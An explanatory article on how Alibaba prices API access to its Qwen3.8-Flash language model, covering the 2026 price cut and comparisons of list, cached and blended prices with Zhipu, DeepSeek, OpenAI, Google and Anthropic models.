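# Qwen3.8-Flash API pricing and price competition among Chinese AI providers

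## How access to AI models is priced

Qwen3.8-Flash is a large language model that reads text, images and video and writes text in reply. The Chinese e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba sells access to it through an application programming interface (API). A developer's software sends a request to Alibaba's servers, which run the model and return its answer, and Alibaba charges by the amount of input and output. Alibaba released the model in August 2026 and cut its price a day later. Rivals had also been cutting their prices. Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026) lists reductions by ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek and Xiaomi in the weeks before mid-June.

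API customers normally pay only for what they use. The same companies also sell monthly plans for chatting with a model or writing code with it, which are priced separately.

### Tokens

Providers charge by the token, a small piece of text such as a common short word, part of a longer word, a number, or a punctuation mark. A program called a tokenizer splits each request into tokens before the model processes it. A single token costs so little that providers quote prices per million tokens.

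OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* puts an English token at about four characters, or three quarters of a word. For Chinese, Qwen Cloud's *Token counting* gives 1.5 characters per token, while the figure in DeepSeek's *Token & Token Usage* works out to nearly 1.7. A Chinese novel of 300,000 characters is therefore between 180,000 and 200,000 tokens. Images and video also become tokens. Qwen's vision models divide an image into squares of 28 by 28 pixels and merge them in groups of four, so an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes 326 tokens. A video's token count is the sum of the tokens for the frames that the system samples.

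The amount of text in a token varies between developers, because each builds its own tokenizer. In *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) ran ten tokenizers on eight kinds of material. The most different tokenizers were 100 per cent apart on strings of digits and on emojis, and roughly 20 to 50 per cent apart on the other six kinds, which included essays, computer code and web pages. Two companies with the same price per million tokens can therefore charge noticeably different amounts for the same document. The study covered tokenizers from models up to 2025, so the exact gaps may have changed, but a price difference of 10 or 20 per cent between two developers' models could easily disappear when prices are compared per character instead of per token.

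### Input, cached input and output

Every provider in this market charges less for the tokens a model reads than for the tokens it writes, because reading uses the hardware more efficiently. To process a token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters (the numbers set during training) from memory and then do arithmetic with them. When the model reads a prompt, all the tokens are already available, so the chip can process thousands in parallel on one fetch and keep its arithmetic units busy. When the model writes, each new token depends on the one before it, so a single conversation needs a new fetch for every token. Providers make up for this by running many customers' conversations side by side, though only up to the point where answers become too slow.

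*Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) calculates that a model with 70 billion parameters uses about 17 per cent of the chips' arithmetic capacity when writing output at practical speeds. Reading input probably uses 50 per cent or more. Input should therefore cost about a third as much as output, which was the ratio in OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o at the time.

Current prices are fairly close to that figure. At launch, Qwen3.8-Flash output cost exactly three times as much as input. In the list prices that *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) collected in October, the ratio is five for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But Alibaba's older Qwen3.5-Flash has a ratio of ten, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing*. A ratio that high is hard to explain by hardware, which suggests that the split between input and output prices is partly a commercial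 choice.

As a model reads a request, it stores intermediate results in a KV cache, which it must read again for every token it writes. Longer requests create a larger cache, so some sellers charge higher rates for them. Alibaba's mid-range Qwen3.7-Plus lists at 2 yuan for input and 8 yuan for output when a request has up to 256,000 input tokens. Above that, both rates triple, and the higher rates apply to the whole request. Qwen3.8-Flash has the same rates for all requests up to a million tokens.

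The KV cache also explains the third price, which is for cache hits. Many applications repeatedly send the same opening text, such as a page of instructions, a contract under discussion or the earlier part of a conversation. If the provider has kept the KV cache for that text, it can skip reading it again and start with the new material. It passes on part of the saving by charging less for a hit. Alibaba Cloud's *qwen3.8-flash* lists 0.1 yuan per million tokens for a hit and 0.8 for fresh input after the August cut. DeepSeek offers a much larger discount, and in its *Models & Pricing*, a hit on the V4-Flash model costs about 3 per cent of the fresh price.

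How much a customer saves through caching depends on how its software arranges the text. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents (programs in which a model works through a task over many calls) that answered research questions by searching the web. Each session began with 10,000 tokens of fixed instructions. Across four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, caching cut the bill by 41 to 80 per cent compared with sessions in which a unique code at the start of the instructions prevented any match. A cache only works if the text is identical from the first token on, so a timestamp near the start would also prevent most of the savings. Caching would save far less with short or constantly changing prompts.

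Storing the text can cost money. Alibaba Cloud's *Context Cache* describes a mode in which the customer asks to store a passage for five minutes, typically at 125 per cent of the input price, and then pays 10 per cent each time the passage is reused. Using the passage twice therefore costs 135 per cent of the input price instead of 200 per cent, so the customer saves money after a single reuse.

### Working out a bill

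Leaving storage charges aside, the bill for a request is:

bill = (fresh input × input price) + (cached input × cache-hit price) + (output × output price)

At launch, Qwen3.8-Flash cost 1 yuan per million input tokens and 3 yuan per million output tokens, according to *阿里云：8月27日12时起下调Qwen3.8-Flash模型模式计费单价* (2026) in the business newspaper Yicai (第一财经). A Chinese report of 30,000 characters is about 20,000 tokens. If none of it is cached, a 2,000-token summary costs 0.026 yuan, of which 0.02 is for input and 0.006 for output. A thousand such summaries cost 26 yuan, or a little under four dollars. Output accounts for 9 per cent of the tokens and 23 per cent of the bill.

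The 2,000 output tokens may include a good deal of reasoning as well as the summary. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers bill it at the output price. In Qwen Cloud's sample response for developers, 245 of the 300 output tokens are reasoning. If the model in the example reasoned at length and wrote 10,000 tokens instead of 2,000, the bill would nearly double to 0.05 yuan, even with the same prices and a summary of the same length.

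Analysts often combine the prices of fresh input, cached input and output into one average, called a blended price, by assuming a mix of the three. A customer with a different mix will pay a different average price.

### Flash models and flagships

Most developers sell a range of models. Alibaba Cloud recommends its Max models for complex tasks and its Flash models for simple ones where speed and cost matter, with Plus models in between. In September 2026 the flagship Qwen3.8-Max cost 12 yuan for input, 15 times the reduced price of Qwen3.8-Flash, and 36 yuan for output, 13 times the reduced Flash price. DeepSeek's price range is much narrower, with V4-Pro costing three times as much as V4-Flash.

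Part of the price gap comes from model size. The computing needed for each token grows with the number of parameters used to process it, and current designs use only some of their parameters at a time. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reports in *实测比DeepSeek便宜的Qwen 3.8 Flash，卷飞了* that Qwen3.8-Flash has 125 billion parameters, of which about 6 billion are active for any one token. It therefore needs much less computing per token than a model with several times as many active parameters. Cost may not explain the whole gap, because a flagship can also command a higher price when fewer rivals match it.

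### List prices and what customers pay

The figures so far are list prices, and Alibaba says on its price pages that promotions and discounts appear elsewhere. The list does show some discounts, including a temporary 20 per cent reduction for Qwen3.7-Plus in September. New customers in the Beijing region get a million free tokens per model, valid for 90 days. On many of its models, Alibaba charges half price for requests that can wait to be processed in batches. Kimi's *Model Pricing* lists a batch rate of 60 per cent of the standard price for Kimi's newest models. These figures do not include prices that large customers negotiate privately.

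DeepSeek charges double on weekdays from 9 a.m. to noon and from 2 to 6 p.m. Beijing time, so a single quoted price for one of its models applies only to peak or off-peak hours.

The price also depends on the region a customer connects to and on where the provider may run the request. Alibaba lists Qwen3.8-Flash at 0.8 and 2.7 yuan in Beijing and at 1.094 and 3.427 yuan in Singapore, which is 37 and 27 per cent more. A customer using the Frankfurt service pays the Beijing price if Alibaba may run the request anywhere in its global network, and the higher price if the request must be processed in the EU.

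Currency conversion probably explains some of the difference. Alibaba's international price for Qwen3.8-Max is 14.988 yuan in its yuan list and $2.00 in *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article on the model's release. That implies about 7.5 yuan to the dollar, whereas *Science Prediction Universe* converted at 6.72 in October. At 6.72, the flagship's international surcharge on input falls from 25 per cent to 12. At either rate, the gap between the two markets looks smaller than it did in October 2025, when Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen LLMs* listed short requests to the Flash model of that time in Singapore at roughly twice the mainland price.

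### The sellers

Eight Chinese companies matter most for what follows:

- Alibaba develops the Qwen models and sells them through Model Studio, a part of its cloud business.
- DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, develops the V4 models and sells them on its own platform.
- Zhipu, a Beijing company that grew out of Tsinghua University, makes the GLM models.
- Moonshot, also in Beijing, makes Kimi.
- MiniMax is a Shanghai start-up whose M3 model is on sale both directly and through other companies' clouds.
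- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sells its Doubao models through its cloud arm, Volcano Engine.
- Tencent, the owner of WeChat, has models of its own and a cloud that also sells other developers' models, MiniMax-M3 among them.
- Xiaomi, best known for phones and cars, makes the MiMo models.

The main US sellers are OpenAI with its GPT models, Anthropic with Claude, and Google with Gemini.

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, or parameters, which is why Tencent can sell a MiniMax model and smaller firms can sell a DeepSeek one. Anyone with enough hardware can download the weights, run the model and charge for access, if the licence allows it. Licences vary, and Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max under a custom one. Merge's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* lists nine companies that sell the model. DeepSeek charges $0.30 for input and $1.20 for output at busy hours. Four of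 the others charge the same, and four charge less. The lowest input price is $0.135, and the lowest output price is $0.42, from a different company that was running a promotion. The other eight companies did not have to pay for training the model, so they can make money at any price above the cost of running it, which puts pressure on the developer's own price.

Outside hosts are not always cheap, however. *LongHarness Bench* (2026), a study of how models handle long texts, bases its test costs on the rates of a service called Tinker. Tinker charges $2.48 and $7.46 for Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, which is more than Alibaba charges for its flagship.

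People in the industry explain low Chinese prices in different ways. A technician at a Beijing AI company told Global Times that better models and cheaper hardware had brought costs down, and said that DeepSeek's V4 series needed only 27 per cent of the computing power of the previous generation. Another insider told the paper that DeepSeek's prices were close to the cost of electricity alone. This could mean that DeepSeek is very efficient, but a price that covers only electricity leaves nothing for chips, so the company could also be losing money to win customers. QbitAI described an escalating price war. Alibaba may be selling one product cheaply and earning its money on others, since its flagship's input price is 15 times that of its Flash model. It is unclear which of these explanations applies to Qwen3.8-Flash.

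## The launch price of Qwen3.8-Flash and the cut a day later

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash on the evening of 26 August 2026. Its launch statement, summarised in OODA Loop's *Alibaba’s Qwen launches Qwen3.8-Flash AI model with lower training costs*, was about better coding and office work and cheaper training. The API price was 1 yuan per million input tokens and 3 yuan per million output tokens. This was one-twelfth the price of Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, according to *DeepSeek的斩杀线一夜被斩杀，便宜大碗才是真旗舰* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet ifanr (爱范儿).

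Zhipu launched its own flash model, GLM-5.3-Flash, the same evening, after a free trial under another name. The business publication LatePost's *智谱推出对标DeepSeek的轻量旗舰模型，由10万国产卡支持* lists the prices as 0.8 yuan for input, 2.8 for output and 0.23 for a cache hit, exactly a tenth of the prices of Zhipu's larger GLM-5.3. Zhipu also halved all three prices for the first two weeks. LatePost describes the model as a rival to DeepSeek's V4-Flash, which had become much more expensive on 17 August.

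Alibaba's new model was therefore more expensive than Zhipu's on both input and output when the two came out. At noon the next day, Alibaba cut the input price by 20 per cent and the output price by 10 per cent.

| Yuan per million tokens | Input | Output | Cache hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash at launch, 26 August | 1 | 3 | probably 0.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash from noon, 27 August | 0.8 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
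| GLM-5.3-Flash, list price | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, first two weeks | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.115 |

The launch price lasted less than a day, much of it overnight, so few customers can have paid much at that rate. Press reports from the next day and a half give different prices. At 13:05 on 27 August, a brief from the news outlet Jiemian (界面新闻), *Qwen3.8-Flash上线千问AI平台* (2026), reported that the model had launched on Alibaba's platform at 0.8 and 2.7 yuan, without mentioning an earlier price. The ifanr article, published just after midnight on 28 August, still gave 1 and 3 yuan.

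A machine-written brief on Alibaba Cloud's cut, published by the news site DoNews, also has the wrong unit, giving the prices per thousand tokens instead of per million. At those prices, reading a 20,000-token report would cost 16 yuan instead of 0.016. The mistake may come from the first news briefs on the cut, since neither Yicai (第一财经) at 12:09 nor National Business Daily at 12:37 stated a unit.

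### Was Alibaba responding to Zhipu?

The timing suggests that the cut was a response to competition. Alibaba had announced the original price only the evening before, and the cost of running a model does not fall by a fifth overnight. At list prices, Qwen3.8-Flash initially cost 25 per cent more than GLM-5.3-Flash for input and 7 per cent more for output. After the cut, input cost the same and output was 0.1 yuan cheaper.

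However, Zhipu was running a promotion that fortnight, so its customers paid less than the list price. Even after the cut, Alibaba charged twice as much as Zhipu for fresh input and nearly twice as much for output. Alibaba's cache hits were 0.015 yuan cheaper, but a customer would have paid less for input overall only if more than 96 per cent of it came from the cache. If Alibaba was responding to Zhipu, it matched the price that Zhipu would charge from about 9 September rather than the promotional price.

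Matching numbers are also fairly weak evidence when prices are this small and round. Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Flash at 1 and 3 yuan, which was exactly one-twelfth of its flagship's price and exactly one-third of the 3 and 9 yuan that DeepSeek charged for V4-Flash at peak hours. Alibaba may have had either comparison in mind, or both, or neither. The reduced price could likewise have been meant to undercut DeepSeek further.

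Alibaba gave no reason for the cut. Alibaba Cloud's notice, as carried by National Business Daily, gives only the starting time and the old and new prices. The closest thing to an explanation is the phrase "highly competitive inference costs" on Alibaba Cloud's page for the model (inference means running a trained model), but that phrase could appear on almost any flash model's page. The cut was still most likely a response to Zhipu, though the only evidence for this is the timing and the prices.

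晚点LatePost argues that customers in China can choose among many models of similar ability, run open-weight models themselves or use free quotas from cloud companies. Sellers therefore cannot price their models as something scarce and have to charge roughly what a standard cloud service would cost. If so, a company that launches a model at 25 per cent above a rival's input price has good reason to cut the price quickly.

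### The full price list

Alibaba Cloud has two sets of prices for the model.

| Yuan per million tokens | Mainland price | International price |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 0.8 | 1.094 |
| Output | 2.7 | 3.427 |
| Cache hit | 0.1 | 0.117 |
| Storing a passage for reuse | 1.25 | 1.458 |

Alibaba's notice of the cut covered only the first two rows, and the cache charges appear to be unchanged since launch. The mainland charges of 1.25 and 0.1 yuan are 125 and 10 per cent of the old input price of 1 yuan, which are Alibaba's usual rates, but 156 and 12.5 per cent of the new price of 0.8 yuan. The 12.5 per cent alone would not be unusual, because Alibaba has the same ratio on its flagship, where *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gives $0.25 for cached input and $2.00 for fresh. But the 156 per cent for storage makes sense only if Alibaba based that charge on the launch price.

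The same arithmetic gives a probable launch price for the international service. If 1.458 yuan is 125 per cent of the original input price, that price was about 1.17 yuan. Alibaba has since reduced it to 1.094 yuan, a cut of 6 per cent, compared with 20 per cent on the mainland. The international surcharge on input would then have risen from about 17 per cent at launch to 37 per cent. So the August cut mostly benefited customers paying the mainland price, which is the one customers would compare with Zhipu's yuan prices. This adds slightly to the case that Alibaba was responding to Zhipu.

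The cache charges stayed the same, so customers who rely on caching gained less from the cut. In the earlier example of a 20,000-token report and a 2,000-token summary, with nothing cached, the bill fell by 18 per cent, from 0.026 yuan to 0.0214. For an agent that reads a million tokens, 90 per cent of them from the cache, and writes 20,000, the bill fell by 10 per cent, from 0.25 yuan to 0.224. The cut also reduced the saving from storing a passage in the cache. Storing it and reusing it once still costs 1.35 yuan per million tokens, but sending it twice without caching now costs 1.6 yuan instead of 2, so the saving fell from a third to a sixth.

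Customers outside mainland China can often get the mainland price. In Virginia and Hong Kong, as in Frankfurt, customers can pay the lower price for requests that can run anywhere or the higher price for requests that must stay local. Tokyo offers only the global option, so everyone there pays the lower price. Singapore offers only the international option. Under that option, Alibaba uses computers anywhere except mainland China, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Model list* (2026).

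Customers who pay the higher price mainly get more control over where their data goes, and the service is not otherwise better. In Virginia, a customer that keeps its requests in the United States can send 15,000 a minute, while one that uses the cheaper global option can send 30,000.

Alibaba offers batch processing for Qwen3.8-Flash only in its Beijing region. If Alibaba's usual half-price batch rate applies, customers there who can wait for answers pay 0.4 yuan for input and 1.35 yuan for output, almost the same as Zhipu's promotional price.

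### Qwen3.8-Flash in Alibaba's range

The price gap between Qwen3.8-Flash and the flagship may reflect the difference in their running costs. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* puts the flagship's active parameters at 95 billion, about 16 times Qwen3.8-Flash's 6 billion, and this ratio is close to that of their prices. Active parameters are only a rough guide to running costs, but the similar ratios make it less likely that Alibaba is underpricing Qwen3.8-Flash and making up for it on the flagship.

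Qwen3.8-Flash is more expensive than Alibaba's earlier flash models. Alibaba Cloud's *qwen-flash* lists the mid-2025 Flash model at 0.15 yuan per million tokens for input and 1.5 for output on requests of up to 128,000 tokens. The 20,000-token report and its summary would cost 0.006 yuan on that model, less than a third of the 0.0214 yuan on Qwen3.8-Flash. Most of the difference comes from the input price, which is more than five times as high, while the output price is less than twice as high.

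International prices have moved up and down from one version to the next:

- Qwen3.5-Flash cost $0.10 for input and $0.40 for output, according to Alibaba Cloud.
- Qwen3.6-Flash, released in April 2026, cost $0.25 and $1.50, according to AI Model Matrix's *Qwen3.6 Flash*.
- Qwen3.7-Flash cost $0.03 and $0.13 on the day before the August launch, according to AnotherWrapper's *Qwen3.7 Flash Pricing* (2026).
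- Qwen3.8-Flash costs about $0.15 and $0.47.

The figures for the 3.6 and 3.7 models come from comparison sites, which tend to show one price per model. That price may be a temporary discount or the rate for short requests. But if the last two entries are right, Alibaba launched its new flash model at five times the input price of the previous one, and the cut on 27 August reversed only a small part of that increase.

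Alibaba compares Qwen3.8-Flash with the mid-range Qwen3.7-Plus, rather than with Qwen3.7-Flash, in its claims about training cost and ability, which 爱范儿 repeats. Alibaba says the new model is better at coding and office tasks. Switching from Qwen3.7-Plus cuts the price by 60 per cent for input and 66 per cent for output. But customers who were satisfied with Qwen3.7-Flash would pay several times more per token for ability they may not need.

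Alibaba seems to want Qwen3.8-Flash to do most everyday work, since it made the model the standard one in its office assistant on the evening of the launch. Zhitong Finance's *Qianwen Office launched Qwen3.8-Flash for the first time* (2026) reports that the standard mode is meant to handle 95 per cent of daily tasks, with a more advanced model for the rest. ifanr sees the same change across the industry. It argues that Flash models used to be cheap because developers left out features such as image input or long contexts, whereas the newest ones keep the features and save money by using few active parameters.

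### The hosted model and the open weights

Alibaba also published the weights of a closely related model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. News reports often treat it and the hosted Qwen3.8-Flash as one product. QbitAI (量子位), for example, opens with the release of Flash-Next and then quotes the API price of Qwen3.8-Flash. For customers, the two differ at least in context length. The open-weight model handles 262,144 tokens as standard and needs an extra technique to reach a million, while the hosted model accepts a million by default.

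The prices of 0.8 and 2.7 yuan are for the hosted service. Customers can also run the open weights on their own hardware. QbitAI quotes an engineer who ran the model on a 4090, a consumer graphics card.

Other hosts have not pushed the price down much. CloudPrice, a comparison site, lists four providers of Alibaba Cloud's Qwen3.8-Flash, with prices starting at $0.15 for input and $0.47 for output, which match Alibaba's international price converted at about 7.3 yuan to the dollar. CloudPrice has only one listing for Flash-Next, at $0.12 and $0.40. At the October exchange rate of 6.72, that is almost exactly Alibaba's mainland price, and it may be that price converted to dollars. By contrast, several hosts undercut DeepSeek's peak price for V4.1 Flash. Alibaba may have priced its model low enough that other companies see little profit in undercutting it.

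Zhipu charges $0.50 per million output tokens for GLM-5.3-Flash abroad, according to 晚点LatePost, so Alibaba is slightly cheaper both there and in China.

### Prices since August

In early November Alibaba Cloud still listed Qwen3.8-Flash at 0.8 and 2.7 yuan, with the same cache charges. In September Alibaba had added Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, a related model that also accepts sound. 凤凰网科技's *阿里发布Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash* (2026), from the news site ifeng, reports that the price of an hour of audio input fell by more than 98 per cent and an hour of audio and video by more than 93 per cent. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash serves a different purpose and did not replace Qwen3.8-Flash.

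Alibaba began the next generation with its expensive flagship, Qwen4-Max, opening a preview on 11 November and putting the model on general sale on 16 November, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). Alibaba lowered its prices generally and made an especially large cut for cache hits, as 杨 (2026) reports in *通义千问 Qwen4-Max 正式上线*. It had not changed the cache charges when it cut the flash model's price in August. Cache hits now cost as little as 0.5 yuan per million tokens, according to 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*. At the end of November, Alibaba raised the new flagship's output speed to more than 100 tokens per second without changing the price, according to DoNews' *阿里Qwen4-Max API输出速度提升至100+ tokens/s，价格不变* (2026).

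No flash model in the Qwen4 series appears to have come out by early December. One is probably on the way, since Alibaba has said it will release small and medium-sized Qwen4 models with open weights. Qwen3.8-Flash was an early preview of the Qwen4 design, so a small Qwen4 model would be its natural successor.

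## Published prices compared with Chinese and US rivals

After its price cut on 27 August 2026, Qwen3.8-Flash was slightly cheaper at list price than Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash and much cheaper than comparable models from DeepSeek, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The gap between the cheapest Chinese and US models narrowed sharply in September, when OpenAI replaced its cheapest model with one at half the price.

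### List prices in late August

Prices are per million tokens. The last five rows show flagships for scale.

| Model | Input, yuan | Cache hit, yuan | Output, yuan | Input, $ | Cache hit, $ | Output, $ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.12 | 0.015 | 0.40 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.8 | 0.23 | 2.8 | 0.12 | 0.034 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, off-peak | 1.5 | 0.05 | 4.5 | 0.22 | 0.007 | 0.66 |
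| DeepSeek V4-Flash, peak | 3 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.44 | 0.014 | 1.32 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2.0 | 0.41 | 8.2 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 1.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.4 | 0.14 | 8.2 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1.20 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 5.1 | 0.51 | 25.5 | 0.75 | 0.075 | 3.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.8 | 0.68 | 34 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 5.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, off-peak | 4.5 | 0.15 | 13.5 | 0.66 | 0.022 | 1.98 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 2.3 | 28 | 1.18 | 0.34 | 4.12 |
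| Qwen3.8-Max | 12 | – | 36 | 1.76 | – | 5.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27 | 2.7 | 136 | 4.00 | 0.40 | 20.00 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 68 | 6.8 | 340 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 50.00 |

DeepSeek publishes prices in both currencies. For the other companies, the price in one currency is converted from the other at 6.8 yuan to the dollar, close to DeepSeek's own rate. 中国证券报's *DeepSeek API服务，8月17日起调价* (2026) lists peak input on V4-Flash at 3 yuan, and DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists it at $0.44, which works out to 6.82 yuan to the dollar. At October's rate of 6.72, the converted dollar prices would be about 1 per cent higher.

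The US prices come from OpenAI on 27 August, Google Cloud on 28 August and, for Anthropic, eesel AI's *Anthropic API pricing in 2026* (2026), dated 8 September. The MiniMax-M3 price is from November and appears in Puter's *MiniMax API Pricing* (2026). MiniMax calls it a permanent half-price discount, so it probably applied in August too. The table omits ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi, which also sell cheap models, so it cannot show whether Qwen3.8-Flash was the cheapest in China.

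The price gap between Chinese and US models depends heavily on which US company's model is compared. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, cost 8.5 times as much as Qwen3.8-Flash for input and nearly 13 times as much for output. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in OpenAI's main range, cost 1.7 times as much as Qwen3.8-Flash for input and 3 times as much for output. At peak hours, DeepSeek V4-Flash cost more than Luna for both input and output.

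Chinese flagships were generally much cheaper than US ones, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 was an exception. *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (吕, 2026) gives K3's output price as 100 yuan, or about $14.70. OpenAI's mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra cost $12 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 $10.

The companies also differ in how much they discount cached input. A cache hit costs 3 per cent of the fresh input price at DeepSeek, 10 per cent on the three cheap US models, 12.5 per cent on Qwen3.8-Flash and 29 per cent on GLM-5.3-Flash. For agents, the cached input price can matter more than the fresh input and output prices.

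### Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek V4-Flash

Qwen3.8-Flash launched at a third of DeepSeek V4-Flash's peak price, and the price cut lowered this to 27 per cent for fresh input and 30 per cent for output. "A third of the price" is roughly right, if slightly high, for a customer who would otherwise pay DeepSeek's peak rates.

Off-peak, Qwen3.8-Flash costs 53 per cent as much for input and 60 per cent as much for output. Peak rates apply for only 35 of the 168 hours in a week, so the real comparison depends on when a customer sends its requests:

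- A service with constant traffic all week would pay DeepSeek an average of 1.81 yuan for input and 5.44 for output. Qwen3.8-Flash costs 44 and 50 per cent as much.
- A Beijing office with steady use from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays would pay 2.67 and 8 yuan, since only the two hours around lunch are off-peak. Qwen3.8-Flash costs 30 and 34 per cent as much.
- A New York office would pay only off-peak rates, because in summer DeepSeek's peak hours fall between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m. there. If the office also had to keep its requests in the United States, it would pay Alibaba's higher price, which is 73 per cent of DeepSeek's for input and 76 per cent for output.

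For cached input, Qwen3.8-Flash costs the same as V4-Flash at peak hours and twice as much off-peak.

### Blended prices

A blended price is the total bill for a given mix of tokens divided by the number of tokens. For example, processing 2 million tokens of fresh input, 8 million of cached input and 1 million of output costs 5.1 yuan on Qwen3.8-Flash (1.6 for fresh input, 0.8 for cached input and 2.7 for output), a blended price of 0.46 yuan per million tokens. The same mix costs 6.24 yuan on GLM-5.3-Flash and 7.9 yuan at DeepSeek V4-Flash's off-peak rates.

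The next table shows the total cost of this mix and two others at August prices. The first mix has no caching and resembles the earlier example of summarising long reports. In the third, 98 per cent of the input comes from the cache, as might happen in a long agent session where each call resends everything so far.

| Bill in yuan | 10m fresh, 1m output | 2m fresh, 8m cached, 1m output | 0.2m fresh, 9.8m cached, 0.1m output |
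|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 10.7 | 5.1 | 1.41 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 10.8 | 6.24 | 2.69 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, off-peak | 19.5 | 7.9 | 1.24 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, peak | 39 | 15.8 | 2.48 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 28.6 | 15.5 | 5.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.8 | 12.0 | 2.42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 76.5 | 39.8 | 8.57 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 102 | 53.0 | 11.42 |

Qwen3.8-Flash is the cheapest in the first two columns, but DeepSeek V4-Flash is cheaper off-peak in the third. Cache hits make up 70 per cent of the Qwen bill in that column, and DeepSeek charges half as much for them. V4-Flash off-peak is cheaper than Qwen3.8-Flash when cached tokens exceed 14 times the fresh tokens plus 36 times the output tokens. In the third column that threshold is 6.4 million, and there are 9.8 million cached tokens. In the second it is 64 million, so Qwen3.8-Flash is clearly cheaper.

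Qwen3.8-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash cost almost the same without caching, but GLM-5.3-Flash costs 22 per cent more in the second mix and 91 per cent more in the third. Alibaba's main price advantage over Zhipu's list price was therefore in cached input, which Alibaba did not mention in its August notice. During Zhipu's half-price fortnight, GLM-5.3-Flash was cheaper than Qwen3.8-Flash in all three mixes, though only by about 4 per cent in the third.

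A single blended price can hide these reversals. Qwen3.8-Flash's blended price is 0.97 yuan per million tokens in the first mix and 0.14 yuan in the third. An analyst could rank either Alibaba or DeepSeek first by choosing a suitable mix, so a blended price means little without the mix used to calculate it.

The calculation also assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens, although tokenizers differ and some models reason at much greater length than others. It also leaves out charges for storing text in the cache. OpenAI and Anthropic charge 125 per cent of the input price for text they store, while Puter found no separate storage charge on MiniMax's price page. If OpenAI stored all the fresh input in the second mix, the bill for GPT-5.6 Luna would rise from 12.0 to 12.6 yuan.

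### Prices in the autumn

Three of the cheap models had successors by late October. DeepSeek (2026) replaced V4-Flash with V4.1 Flash on 10 September, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Luna the same month, and MiniMax released M3.1-Flash on 19 October. The next table uses the same exchange rate as before and gives the latest prices for customers outside mainland China, who can most easily choose between Chinese and US models.

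| Model | Date | Input, yuan | Cache hit, yuan | Output, yuan | Input, $ | Cache hit, $ | Output, $ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash, global | 3 November | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.12 | 0.015 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, international | 3 November | 1.09 | 0.12 | 3.43 | 0.16 | 0.017 | 0.50 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 12 October | 1.02 | 0.20 | 3.4 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | 19 October | 1.02 | 0.02 | 4.1 | 0.15 | 0.003 | 0.60 |
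| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | 19 October | 2.04 | 0.04 | 8.2 | 0.30 | 0.006 | 1.20 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | November | 1.02 | 0.10 | 4.1 | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.60 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27 September | 0.68 | 0.07 | 3.4 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | until 31 December | 5.1 | 0.51 | 25.5 | 0.75 | 0.075 | 3.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 October | 6.8 | 0.68 | 34 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 5.00 |
| GLM-5.3 (flagship), on Cloudflare | undated | 9.5 | 1.8 | 30 | 1.40 | 0.26 | 4.40 |
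| GPT-6 Astra (flagship) | 27 September | 68 | 6.8 | 340 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 50.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (flagship) | November | 54 | 1.4 | 272 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |

The DeepSeek figures come from Yotta Labs (2026). The Anthropic figures come from the company's *Pricing* and, for its flagship, *Claude Fable 5.2*. Cloudflare, a US company, hosts Zhipu's flagship alongside other developers' models. The OpenAI prices predate the mid-November release of GPT-6.2.

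Excluding DeepSeek's peak rates and Alibaba's global option, the four Chinese developers now charged nearly the same prices abroad, at $0.15 or $0.16 for input and $0.50 or $0.60 for output. They may have been watching one another's prices, but $0.15 is also about 1 yuan, so some may instead have converted that round price into dollars.

Zhipu, like Alibaba, charges more abroad than in mainland China. *GLM-5.3-Flash pricing* (Adi, 2026) reproduces Zhipu's dollar list, which works out to 1.02 yuan for input and 3.4 for output, compared with 0.8 and 2.8 on the mainland. That is 28 per cent more for input and 21 per cent more for output. Comparisons based on mainland prices therefore overstate how much a foreign customer would save by choosing Zhipu. DeepSeek's two August lists, by contrast, had almost the same prices.

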